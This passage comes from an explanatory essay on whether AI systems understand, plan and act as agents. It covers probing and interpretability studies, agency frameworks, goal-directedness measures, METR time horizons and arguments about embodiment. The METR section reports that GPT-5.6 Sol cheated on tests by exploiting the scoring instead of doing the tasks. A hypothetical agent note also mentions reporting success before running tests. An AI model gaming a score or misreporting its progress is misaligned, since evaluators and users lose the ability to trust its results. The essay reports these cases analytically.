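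For the sum 36 + 59, researchers found two paths working in parallel in the model. One estimated the rough size of the answer, the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and together they gave 95. The second path is a lookup table that needs at most 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, whereas a table of complete sums for numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000. Children who learn to add memorise a similar table of digit sums. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to work out the year of a journal from its volume number, so the model wasn't limited to recognising written sums.

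When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. This explanation evidently came from text about arithmetic and did not describe what the model had done. People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision, so the model's mistake isn't evidence against intelligence. But asking a model how it works is less reliable than examining its internal computation.

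These results cover short prompts in one model, which is now old. The researchers said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is also much simpler than planning a week's work. But the experiments do establish that at least some of this model's answers come from procedures that combine intermediate results, because changing an intermediate result changed the answer accordingly.

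### A board and a street map

A system might go further and represent the situation it is dealing with, which researchers call having a *world model*. In 2022, Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. The model learned to continue the lists with legal moves. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was correct about 98% of the time.

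A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's internal activity to match a board with one piece flipped. The model's next moves became legal for the altered board, even when no real game could have reached it. No list of games could contain moves for such a position, so the model had learned something about the board beyond the sequences it had seen.

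Keyon Vafa and his colleagues got a less favourable result in 2024, when they trained models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models gave was possible, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions included streets that do not exist and flyovers that would have to cross other roads. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing the models to find detours, one model's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%, far lower than a driver with an accurate map would have achieved.

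Both experiments used small models trained on a single task, so we can't infer from either what a large language model represents. But they show that correct behaviour can come from quite different inner processes. The difference became clear only when the models faced an unusual situation, an impossible board or a closed street.

### Definitions that models could not apply

In 2025, a team led by Marina Mancoridis, which also included Vafa, introduced the term *Potemkin understanding*. A teacher can test whether a student understands a concept with a few well-chosen questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. For example, a student who can correctly explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. If models misunderstand in other ways, they could answer the teacher's questions correctly without the understanding that such answers indicate in people.

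The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when they had to write or edit an example of it. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem's missing word with one that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that its answer was wrong.

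A person can know what a sonnet is and write a bad one, so failing to produce an example does not prove that someone lacks the concept. The rhyme case is harder to explain this way, because anyone who can recognise a rhyme can easily find one. This is a test of behaviour, like Turing's game, and it can't show what process led to the mistakes. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. Even so, a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student.

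This fits the evidence from inside models. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a workable procedure for adding two numbers, but a model can have such a procedure for addition and only a loose set of associations for game theory. Whether a system really understands or only matches patterns may therefore depend on which of its abilities is being considered.

### A library or an agent?

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans think such questions start from the wrong comparison. They argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are *cultural and social technologies*, more like writing, print, markets or bureaucracies than like individual minds. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and people rely on it without asking whether it is intelligent. Similarly, a language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing into a form people can consult.

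Mitchell explains that much can depend on what we compare a model to. Giving it an IQ test seems natural if we think of it as a person and odd if we think of it as a library. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks and creating new knowledge, a defence that would not work if we thought of the model as a library.

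Gopnik and her colleagues had earlier distinguished imitation from innovation. In one experiment, they asked children and language models whether they would use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is most associated with drawing, but the teapot has a round base that can be traced. Children chose the teapot somewhat more often than the models did. The researchers concluded that models are good at passing on what people already know, and that discovering something new requires exploring the world and finding out what works.

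Reinforcement learning weakens this conclusion, because training by trial and error rewards code that works, whether or not it resembles what people have written. AlphaZero had no human games to imitate. How much trial and error adds is less clear for language models. Yang Yue and his colleagues found in 2025 that models with this training solved more problems on the first attempt, but that the same models without it solved at least as many when both were allowed hundreds of attempts. The training seemed to make good solutions more frequent without creating new ones. Researchers at NVIDIA then trained a model for longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed to solve at every number of attempts they tested.

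The cultural-technology view is therefore a better fit for a model trained only to predict text than for an agent that runs experiments and revises its plan when they fail. Most of the agent's knowledge still comes from human writers, but people also learn mostly from others, and we don't credit their solution to a new problem to their teachers. Block made a similar distinction between a machine that repeats an answer someone else composed and one that uses what it was given to work out its own answer.

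The view may still be right about how these systems will affect society, which was much of its purpose. But calling something a technology describes what people use it for and leaves open what it can do. For example, a guide dog's use as a mobility aid is no reason to doubt its intelligence.

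## What planning and acting add: agency and goals

Although nobody thinks a library is trying to achieve anything, people routinely say that a coding agent is trying to fix a bug. Legg and Hutter took this way of talking for granted when they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals. Whether a coding agent is literally trying to do something depends on what counts as being an agent and having a goal, and proposed standards differ enormously.

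### Weak and demanding senses of agency

The lowest standard for agency comes from computer science. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent. In the broadest, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent is anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. A thermostat is an agent in this *weak sense*. Van Duijn and colleagues also require an agent to adapt how it acts in response to feedback, which an ordinary thermostat doesn't do.

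Philosophers have proposed more demanding senses:

- On the *intentional* view, an agent acts because of what it believes and wants. Someone reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and believes that the cup contains some. If a muscle spasm moved her arm to the same place, she would not have acted. Critics of this view reply that people also act without any prior intention, as when they jump up to dance on hearing music.
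- On the *hierarchical* view, associated with Harry Frankfurt, the fullest kind of agency includes reflecting on one's own motives. A dog eats when it is hungry. A person can notice that she eats when she is anxious, disapprove of this, and decide to stop.
- *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the idea that some things are *up to* an agent. It discusses the philosopher Helen Steward, who argues that nothing could be up to anyone if the past fixed everything that happens.

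The hotel's coding agent clearly meets the first two standards, the weak sense and adaptation. The intentional view is harder to apply. During the repair, the agent's context contained the owner's request and the finding that the display code was sound. Both influenced what it did next, much as a desire and a belief would. If a belief is just a state that carries information and guides action, the agent had one. Someone who thinks beliefs require more will disagree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this dispute by not requiring an AI agent to have mental states like ours.

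The agent could also write in its notes, "I tend to report success before running all the tests, so run them first." The note resembles reflection and would change what the agent does next time, but it is weak evidence that the agent has any attitude of its own to its motives, because the agent would follow the line just as readily if the owner had written it. Steward's condition is a poor way to separate people from machines, because it also excludes people if their brains are deterministic.

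### Planning and habit

An agent can choose actions by habit or by planning. A *habit* links a situation directly to an action. An agent that uses *planning* predicts the result of each possible action with a world model, which may be part of a neural network or a separate simulator, and then picks the action with the best predicted result. Lassiter and Bent describe a similar distinction among agent designs. *Reactive* agents follow fixed rules linking conditions to actions, *deliberative* agents reason with a representation of their surroundings, and hybrids combine the two.

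It is often hard to tell from behaviour whether something is pursuing a goal or following a habit. Psychologists use two tests on rats. In the first, they train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less the next time it sees the lever, it was pressing to get the food. If it presses as before, it was following a habit. In the second, they change what the lever does, so that food arrives just as often without a press, and see whether the rat stops pressing. We can test machines in similar ways.

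| | If the goal changes | If actions have different effects |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Adjusts to a new temperature setting | Keeps cooling a cold room if someone has wired it backwards |
| AlphaGo | Needs retraining to aim for the biggest possible margin | Needs a programmer to change the rules in its simulator |
| Coding agent | Can take a new goal from a sentence | Can find out from a failed test and try something else |

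The thermostat adjusts to a new goal only in the sense that its rule includes a number someone can change, and it predicts nothing.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combines habit and planning. One network suggests promising moves without looking ahead, and another estimates the chance of winning from a position. A search procedure then plays out possible continuations, using both networks to choose which to explore. Ratings for a later version, AlphaGo Zero, show how much the search adds. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, the full program was rated 5,185 and its network without search 3,055. This difference means the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network's rating was close to that of the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion, so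 a learned habit can be extremely good even without planning.

AlphaGo can look many moves ahead in positions nobody has seen before, but its planning is also inflexible, because it learned the value of positions for only one goal, winning. The coding agent looks ahead much less reliably but can pursue far more kinds of goals. Planning ability therefore includes at least two things, foresight and the ability to use it for new goals, and a system can be strong in one and weak in the other.

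A coding agent learns in training to write text that looks like a plan. If that text affects what the agent does, and the agent revises it when a test fails, then the agent is planning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives some idea of how much the written reasoning matters. It estimates that Astra, answering without any, has about an even chance of solving problems that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. This is a rough estimate from tasks that were almost too easy to measure Astra's ability, but it is far below the many hours that leading agents reach on software tasks when they can reason and use tools. It is also well above zero, and some looking ahead happens inside the network, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line.

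### Four dimensions of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree and describe it along four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5.

| Dimension | What it measures | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (A) | How far the system can act without outside direction | One automated task, with direct oversight of the rest | All tasks, without oversight |
| Efficacy (E) | How much it can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters | Limited effects in a simulation | Near-complete control of a physical environment |
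| Goal complexity (GC) | How intricate a goal it can pursue | One goal, pursued directly | Goals of its own making, without limit |
| Generality (G) | How many kinds of task it can handle | One task, such as a single game | The whole range of human cognitive tasks |

A system's efficacy rating depends on its impact and its environment. The impact can be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The environment can be simulated, physical or *mediated*, meaning that people have to carry out or interpret what the system produces. Intermediate impact in a mediated environment is rated E.3, and so is constrained impact in a physical one.

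Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled four systems. We added the last row, which is our estimate of where Claude Fable 5.2 falls on their scales when it works in a coding harness on software that nobody depends on yet.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
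| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent (our reading) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 or 4 |

We give Fable a 4 for autonomy because it can finish a software project inside a folder without step-by-step direction, as in the eight-day operating-system project Anthropic described. Its efficacy would rise to 4 if someone let it change a live payment system, even though the model would be the same. It breaks large jobs into many parts and coordinates subagents, which fits level 4 for goal complexity, but it doesn't generate goals without limit. Generality is the hardest to judge, because level 4 requires success in most areas of human cognition and nobody seems to have published a full cognitive profile of Fable.

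An overall ranking would hide much of what the profiles show. ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than a Waymo car but much less autonomous. The goal-complexity scale is also easy to misread because it mainly measures the structure of the goals a system can take on, rather than how well the system pursues them. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher on it than AlphaGo, which plans far better. The scales are also coarse. Our profiles of Fable and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by only one or two steps, although Fable can complete much longer jobs.

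Autonomy and efficacy also depend partly on what people permit. If the hotel's owner starts requiring approval for every edit, the agent has less autonomy but the same abilities. A profile therefore serves its purpose of helping people decide how closely to supervise a system, but only part of it describes intelligence.

### Whose goals are they?

The seven definitions differ on where an agent's goals come from. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser wrote in 1997 that an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda", whereas Michael Wooldridge wrote in 1999 that agents act to meet their design objectives. According to Lassiter and Bent, OpenAI stresses in its definition that agents do tasks on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes Singapore's government framework, in which agents work towards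 "a user-defined goal".

These can all be partly right, because a single job involves several goals. In the hotel repair, the owner supplied the main goal, a booking program that works. The agent set subgoals nobody had asked for, such as reproducing the fault. Training gave it standing tendencies, such as to be helpful and perhaps to keep answers short. These goals and tendencies can conflict. For example, an agent trained to finish quickly may skip a check the owner would have wanted.

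A goal that comes from someone else can still be one's own. An employee may come to care about a project more than the manager who assigned it does. She can also refuse it, drop it if it stops making sense, or keep working on it after the manager has lost interest. A coding agent can refuse some requests, because developers train it to, and it can question a request that makes no sense. But when the task ends, it normally has nothing that it keeps trying to do. So its main goals are borrowed in a fairly strong sense, even though it works out for itself how to reach them.

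### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires, in the only sense that matters, if we can reliably predict its behaviour in many different situations by treating it as a rational agent. He thought we should stop looking for a further fact about whether it really has goals. He called treating a system as a rational agent the *intentional stance*. We work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Dennett distinguished this from the *physical stance*, which uses the laws of physics to predict what something will do, and the *design stance*, which assumes that it will work as its designer intended. Most people use the design stance to predict what an alarm clock will do.

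The stance works well for a chess program, because someone who knows nothing about its code can predict that it will move its queen out of danger. Saying that a lectern "wants" to stay where it is and "believes" that it is already there adds nothing, because ordinary physics predicts the same thing. The stance adds little for a thermostat, since one simple rule covers all its behaviour. A coding agent is much closer to the chess program. A programmer who knows what it is trying to repair can often predict its next edit, which nobody could do from its billions of weights.

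Block's lookup machine is a serious problem for this view. The intentional stance would predict the machine's replies as well as it predicts a person's, yet the beliefs it attributes to the machine would not explain anything. Dennett's defenders can reply that nobody could build the machine, but, as with the same reply to Block, this only supports treating behaviour as evidence of beliefs, not as all there is to having them. Language models raise a more practical difficulty, because the stance predicts well only while a system behaves rationally. No sensible list of a model's beliefs and desires would predict that it would explain a rhyme scheme and then break it.

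### Does agency depend on the observer?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and his colleagues argue that we can call a system an agent only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices the observer must make first. They claim this for each of four properties that agency requires: being an individual, being the source of one's actions, having goals, and adapting.

Individuality is the easiest to see. We could draw the boundary of the hotel's agent around the model alone, around the model and harness, or around the model, harness and file of notes. As we saw, the system learned from the repair only if we count the file as part of it.

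Whether a system counts as an agent depends on which causes we include. Zachary Kenton and his colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. By this test, a thermostat on its own is not an agent, because it would behave the same way even if turning the heater on cooled the room. But if heaters cooled rooms, its designer would have wired it the other way round. If we include the design process among the causes, the thermostat's behaviour does depend on the effects of its actions, so it counts as an agent.

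Goals have the same difficulty, because any behaviour perfectly achieves at least one goal, that of behaving in exactly that way. We can say that a rock has no goals only if we make a further choice to rule out such trivial ones.

The argument shows that "Is it an agent?" is an incomplete question, but it is less convincing as a reason to call the choices arbitrary. Speed also depends on a reference frame, yet a car's speed relative to the road is a plain fact, and the police have a good reason to choose the road. Similarly, someone who wants to know what would happen if the harness lost the notes has a good reason to draw the boundary around the model and harness and leave the file outside. Mountains and people also have blurred boundaries, and we don't conclude that they exist only relative to an observer. In practice, anyone who calls a system an agent should state where they draw the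 boundary, just as they should state whether a test covers the model or the whole system.

### Agency without intelligence

In a 2023 paper on ChatGPT, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, described AI as a new form of agency that succeeds without intelligence. A dishwasher can clean plates without washing them as a person does, since engineers designed a box in which hot water and a timer are enough. Floridi thinks AI often succeeds in the same way, because people adapt the surroundings to suit the machine. On this view, a language model works with the statistical structure of text and doesn't need its meaning.

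This is a useful warning against anthropomorphism, and the view fits many older systems well, but it fits less well where nobody has prepared the surroundings for the task. The developers of the hotel's program did not arrange their code so that an AI could find the fault, and the ARC-AGI-3 games withhold the rules on purpose. Floridi could reply that software and small grid games are already tidy digital worlds of the kind in which machines do well. But people also work in surroundings that others have tidied, such as offices and libraries, and we still credit them with intelligence when they solve a new problem there.

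The disagreement is mostly about what "intelligence" means. If it means reaching goals in many environments or learning new skills efficiently, agency that adapts to enough unfamiliar situations is a form of intelligence by definition. If it also requires understanding what one's symbols mean, success in action isn't enough to show whether a system is intelligent, and Floridi's position is close to Searle's.

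### Having an ability and using it

An agent can fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't make full use of one. Everyday observation rarely separates the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do so by defining *goal-directedness* as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

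goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result).

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if that isn't very well, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Averaging repeated measurements divides the typical error by the square root of their number, so for an 8-centimetre block it falls from 0.8 centimetres after one measurement to 0.2 after sixteen.

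To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers first asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of the tower task. Each simulation took a set of real block heights, added errors like those the model made when it only had to measure, and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average result is what the model would achieve if it measured just as carefully in the tower task.

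Suppose there are four blocks. Towers of two blocks chosen at random average 15 centimetres, and towers of the two tallest average 17. If the simulation gives 16.8 for a model and its actual towers average 16.2, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. The model loses 0.2 centimetres because its measuring is imperfect even at its best, and another 0.6 because it doesn't measure as well as it can.

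The other tasks used the same method. In one, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and extracts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 and earlier. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the towers, so its goal-directedness was lower.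 The order of the models stayed roughly the same across the tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to make the models fully goal-directed.

These results are good evidence that performance and goal-directedness do not always go together. They are weaker evidence of anything like laziness. A model might fail to see how the parts of a task fit together, though the logs suggest that the models nearly always understood this. Longer tasks also fill more of the context, but the researchers found that this did not explain the drop. Training to give short answers is harder to rule out, and a model trained that way would be pursuing a second goal, not lacking motivation. The method also assumes that models try their hardest on the small tasks. If they don't, it underestimates their ability and makes them look more goal-directed than they are.

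The study left out reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies, so it provides little evidence about current agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also separates ability from goal-directedness, and examines the network's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The agent it tested coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, but was also affected by cues that only looked like goals. A high score on either kind of test would not make something much of an agent. Everitt's formula divides by ability, so a thermostat that always performs as well as it can would score 1.

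### METR's time horizon

To find how long a task an agent can complete, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the agent try the same ones. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. In a simple form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the *50% time horizon*, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the agent completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

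The horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent works. An agent might finish in 40 minutes a task that takes a human 12 hours, and the fact that Fable 5.2 ran for eight days does not mean it has an eight-day horizon.

| Model | Release or first result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
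| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures are from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last is from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The rise suggests a real improvement in sustained action. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it said that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. But longer tasks also tend to be harder in other ways, so the horizon reflects both persistence and difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore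 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Individual horizons are very uncertain. Lee reports that METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and too few remained to show its limit. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks. The trend is more certain, and METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in November, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed doubling times by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change each horizon by a factor of 2.3.

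The result can also depend heavily on what counts as success, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. The model cheated in many of METR's tests, for instance by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's figure in June was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours under an intermediate treatment. METR considered none of these figures robust. A model that cheats can be highly goal-directed, but towards the score rather than what the testers wanted. Measuring sustained action with a single number therefore requires deciding whose goal the agent was supposed to reach.

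Critics also object to the 50% standard. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it doesn't measure reliability. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, it would have a 90% chance of completing a task of about 2.4 hours, and a 99% chance only for a task of about 14 minutes. Real agents may not follow this pattern, but anyone who wants to leave one unsupervised needs the higher success rates.

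The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely short, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that agents doing real work at those companies manage much shorter jobs than METR's results suggest, and that the gap has been growing. Some of that gap may arise because agents lack background knowledge about a particular company, which would also slow down a skilled newcomer.

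METR has started to test such work more directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already made that training 33 times faster. Each model had up to $10,000 to spend. The best two made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and METR estimated that agents were better value than people only on budgets of at most $3,300. This fits an earlier pattern, in which agents made quick progress on small budgets and people overtook them on larger ones.

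METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where success takes judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and, when asked to design new tests of AI, produced none that METR's staff considered useful. An agent that can work towards a stated goal for the equivalent of two human working days may still be poor at deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

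## Acting in the physical world and the need for a body

METR's tasks all take place on a computer, and so does most of what language-model agents are good at. Many researchers think this leaves out something essential, because every intelligent being we knew of before computers had a body. They make three different claims:

- Being intelligent requires a body.
- Becoming intelligent requires a body, even if a system could later do without one.
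- Skill in the physical world is one part of general intelligence.

Suppose a mathematician becomes completely paralysed at forty and goes on proving theorems. She is still intelligent, so being intelligent doesn't require a body that can move. But she learned to count and talk while she could still move, so her case is not evidence about whether intelligence can develop without such a body. Physical skill might also be part of general intelligence, in which case she has lost that part.

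### Robots without maps

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that AI research should have started with sensing and movement. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could sense their surroundings and move around in them, but only a tiny fraction of that time to add language and expert knowledge. Brooks concluded that the later abilities must be fairly simple once the earlier ones are in place. When a program reasons about a simplified description of a room, a person has already done the hard part by deciding what matters in the room.

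Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours that all ran at once. The lowest layer steered the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. None of them used a central map or plan, because the robot could check the world itself. Brooks allowed for some inner representation, although many readers thought he rejected it altogether. A later historical study that shares the title of his paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that robots could have "partial models of the world".

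In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks that even researchers who want to study complete agents in real environments don't need robots, because operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them are much cheaper. The hotel's coding agent fits his description, because it found out about the monthly report by acting and seeing what happened.

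If a "body" is anything that lets a system sense and affect its surroundings, the coding agent has one, and saying that intelligence requires a body rules out very few systems. If a body must have working limbs, intelligence doesn't require one. After a stroke in 1995, the French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid, but he composed a memoir in his head and dictated it by blinking when an assistant reading out the alphabet reached the right letter.

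### Something to lose

*Enactivists* think that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, argue that giving a computer sensors and motors is therefore not enough to give it goals of its own. Their example, taken from the philosopher Hans Jonas, is a torpedo that steers towards its target. The torpedo continues to exist whether or not it is running, so it has nothing at stake, whereas an organism has to keep working to exist. On this view, a system has its own goals only if it continually produces and maintains itself and acts to avoid conditions that would destroy it.

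In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply similar conditions to language models. They argue that a model isn't the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own goals, and is only partly the source of its interactions. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and deny that it is an autonomous agent. But they accept that it can do purposeful tasks, and they warn against dismissing such systems as mere statistics.

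This argument excludes robots as well as chatbots, since a driverless car doesn't have to maintain its own existence either. Bauby meets the enactivists' conditions because his body was alive, whether or not it could move. The enactivists require life, or something organised like it, rather than a body in the ordinary sense.

Froese and Ziemke's argument is also mainly about whether anything matters to a system, not about what it can do. Whether a system can die, for example, doesn't affect whether a proof it writes is valid. They concede that their conclusion isn't logically necessary and ask readers to judge it by how well the whole theory fits together. Someone could accept the theory as an account of what it means for a system to have its own goals, and still call a system intelligent because it reaches the goals people give it.

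### The Chinese dictionary

The *symbol grounding problem* is how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad illustrates it with the example of learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Every definition leads to more words you don't understand. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, and impossible for someone learning a first language. He argues that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as the first-language learner, and that its symbols mean something only to the people who read them.

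In his solution, a system first forms copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and uses them to tell one horse from another. It then learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and the word "horse" becomes the name for things with those features. Once it has also learned "stripes" in this way, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it sees.

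In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) counts grounding among 23 constraints on general intelligence and argues that making models bigger cannot by itself satisfy all of them. A model trained only on text has no direct connection between its words and things. But most leading models also learn from pictures, and a model that can pick out horses in new photographs has something close to Harnad's learned features. Harnad's solution clearly requires senses, but it is much less clear that it requires arms and legs.

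### Children who never walked

Some developmental psychologists think babies start paying attention to the layout of a room once they can move around in it, because they then need that information (described in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*).

Spinal muscular atrophy offers a partial test because it destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Without treatment, children with type 1 never sit unaided, and those with type 2 can sit but never walk unaided. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children with significant cognitive impairment and suggests that severe paralysis may be related to delays. But the paper also cites a study in which children with type 2 had no difficulty with complex spatial relations.

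The delays in type 1 may have other causes, such as long illness. Many of these children cannot speak or point, so ordinary tests may underestimate their abilities. A systematic review, *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, recommends testing them with eye-tracking and finds the studies hard to compare because they examined different abilities. It also describes five one-year-olds with the disease who learned to drive powered wheelchairs independently. Such wheelchairs may therefore replace some of the experience that other children get from crawling.

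The children with type 2 are good evidence that spatial understanding can develop without walking, but they could still see, touch things and choose where to look, so they don't show that it can develop without a body.

### What models learn about space

Ordinary text contains much more information about the world than Harnad's dictionary does. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the names of thousands of places to Llama 2, a language model trained only on text. They trained a probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. For places around the world, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in location. Text can contain this information because writers mention neighbouring towns together and describe one as north of another. As with the Othello experiment, a successful probe doesn't by itself show that the model uses the information.

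In late 2024, Jihan Yang and his colleagues tested models' spatial reasoning with questions about videos of indoor spaces, such as which way someone standing at the stove would turn to face the sofa. People got 79% right, about 33 points more than the best model. The gap was much smaller when they estimated sizes and distances. These models are old, but GPT-5 also lost points for spatial reasoning in its 2025 cognitive profile. So models can learn a good deal about space without moving, but it is still uncertain whether text and pictures alone can give them everything people learn by moving around.

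### An artificial beaver

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposes an *embodied Turing test*. A robotic or simulated animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from that of the real animal. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Researchers would compare the artificial animals with recordings of real ones, starting with simple animals such as worms and flies and working up to primates.

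Their reason is that the brain circuits that control movement already have adaptability, flexibility and the ability to generalise from a few observations. They expected matching animals to be most of the work of building general AI, and the step from there to human-level intelligence to be much smaller. So far, development has gone in almost the opposite order. Models can solve very hard mathematics problems, but no robot can look after itself as a rat does. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador still stresses that even the simplest animals live for years without supervision, and that a human brain runs on only about 20 watts. This evidence supports treating physical skill as part of general intelligence, but not the claim that machines have to master it first.

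One objection is that physical skill combines understanding with control of a body. The tests AGI Society lists include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In his later years, the physicist Stephen Hawking could not have done this, but he could have told a helper where to look and what to try if the machine jammed. It would be odd to conclude that his intelligence was less general than the helper's. A cognitive profile should therefore score physical understanding separately from control, although the two overlap, since pouring coffee well depends on predicting how it will flow.

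### Moravec's paradox

*Moravec's paradox* is the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Zador and colleagues quote his explanation that abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and depends on much older sensorimotor knowledge. People use that knowledge without effort or awareness, so they underestimate how complicated it is.

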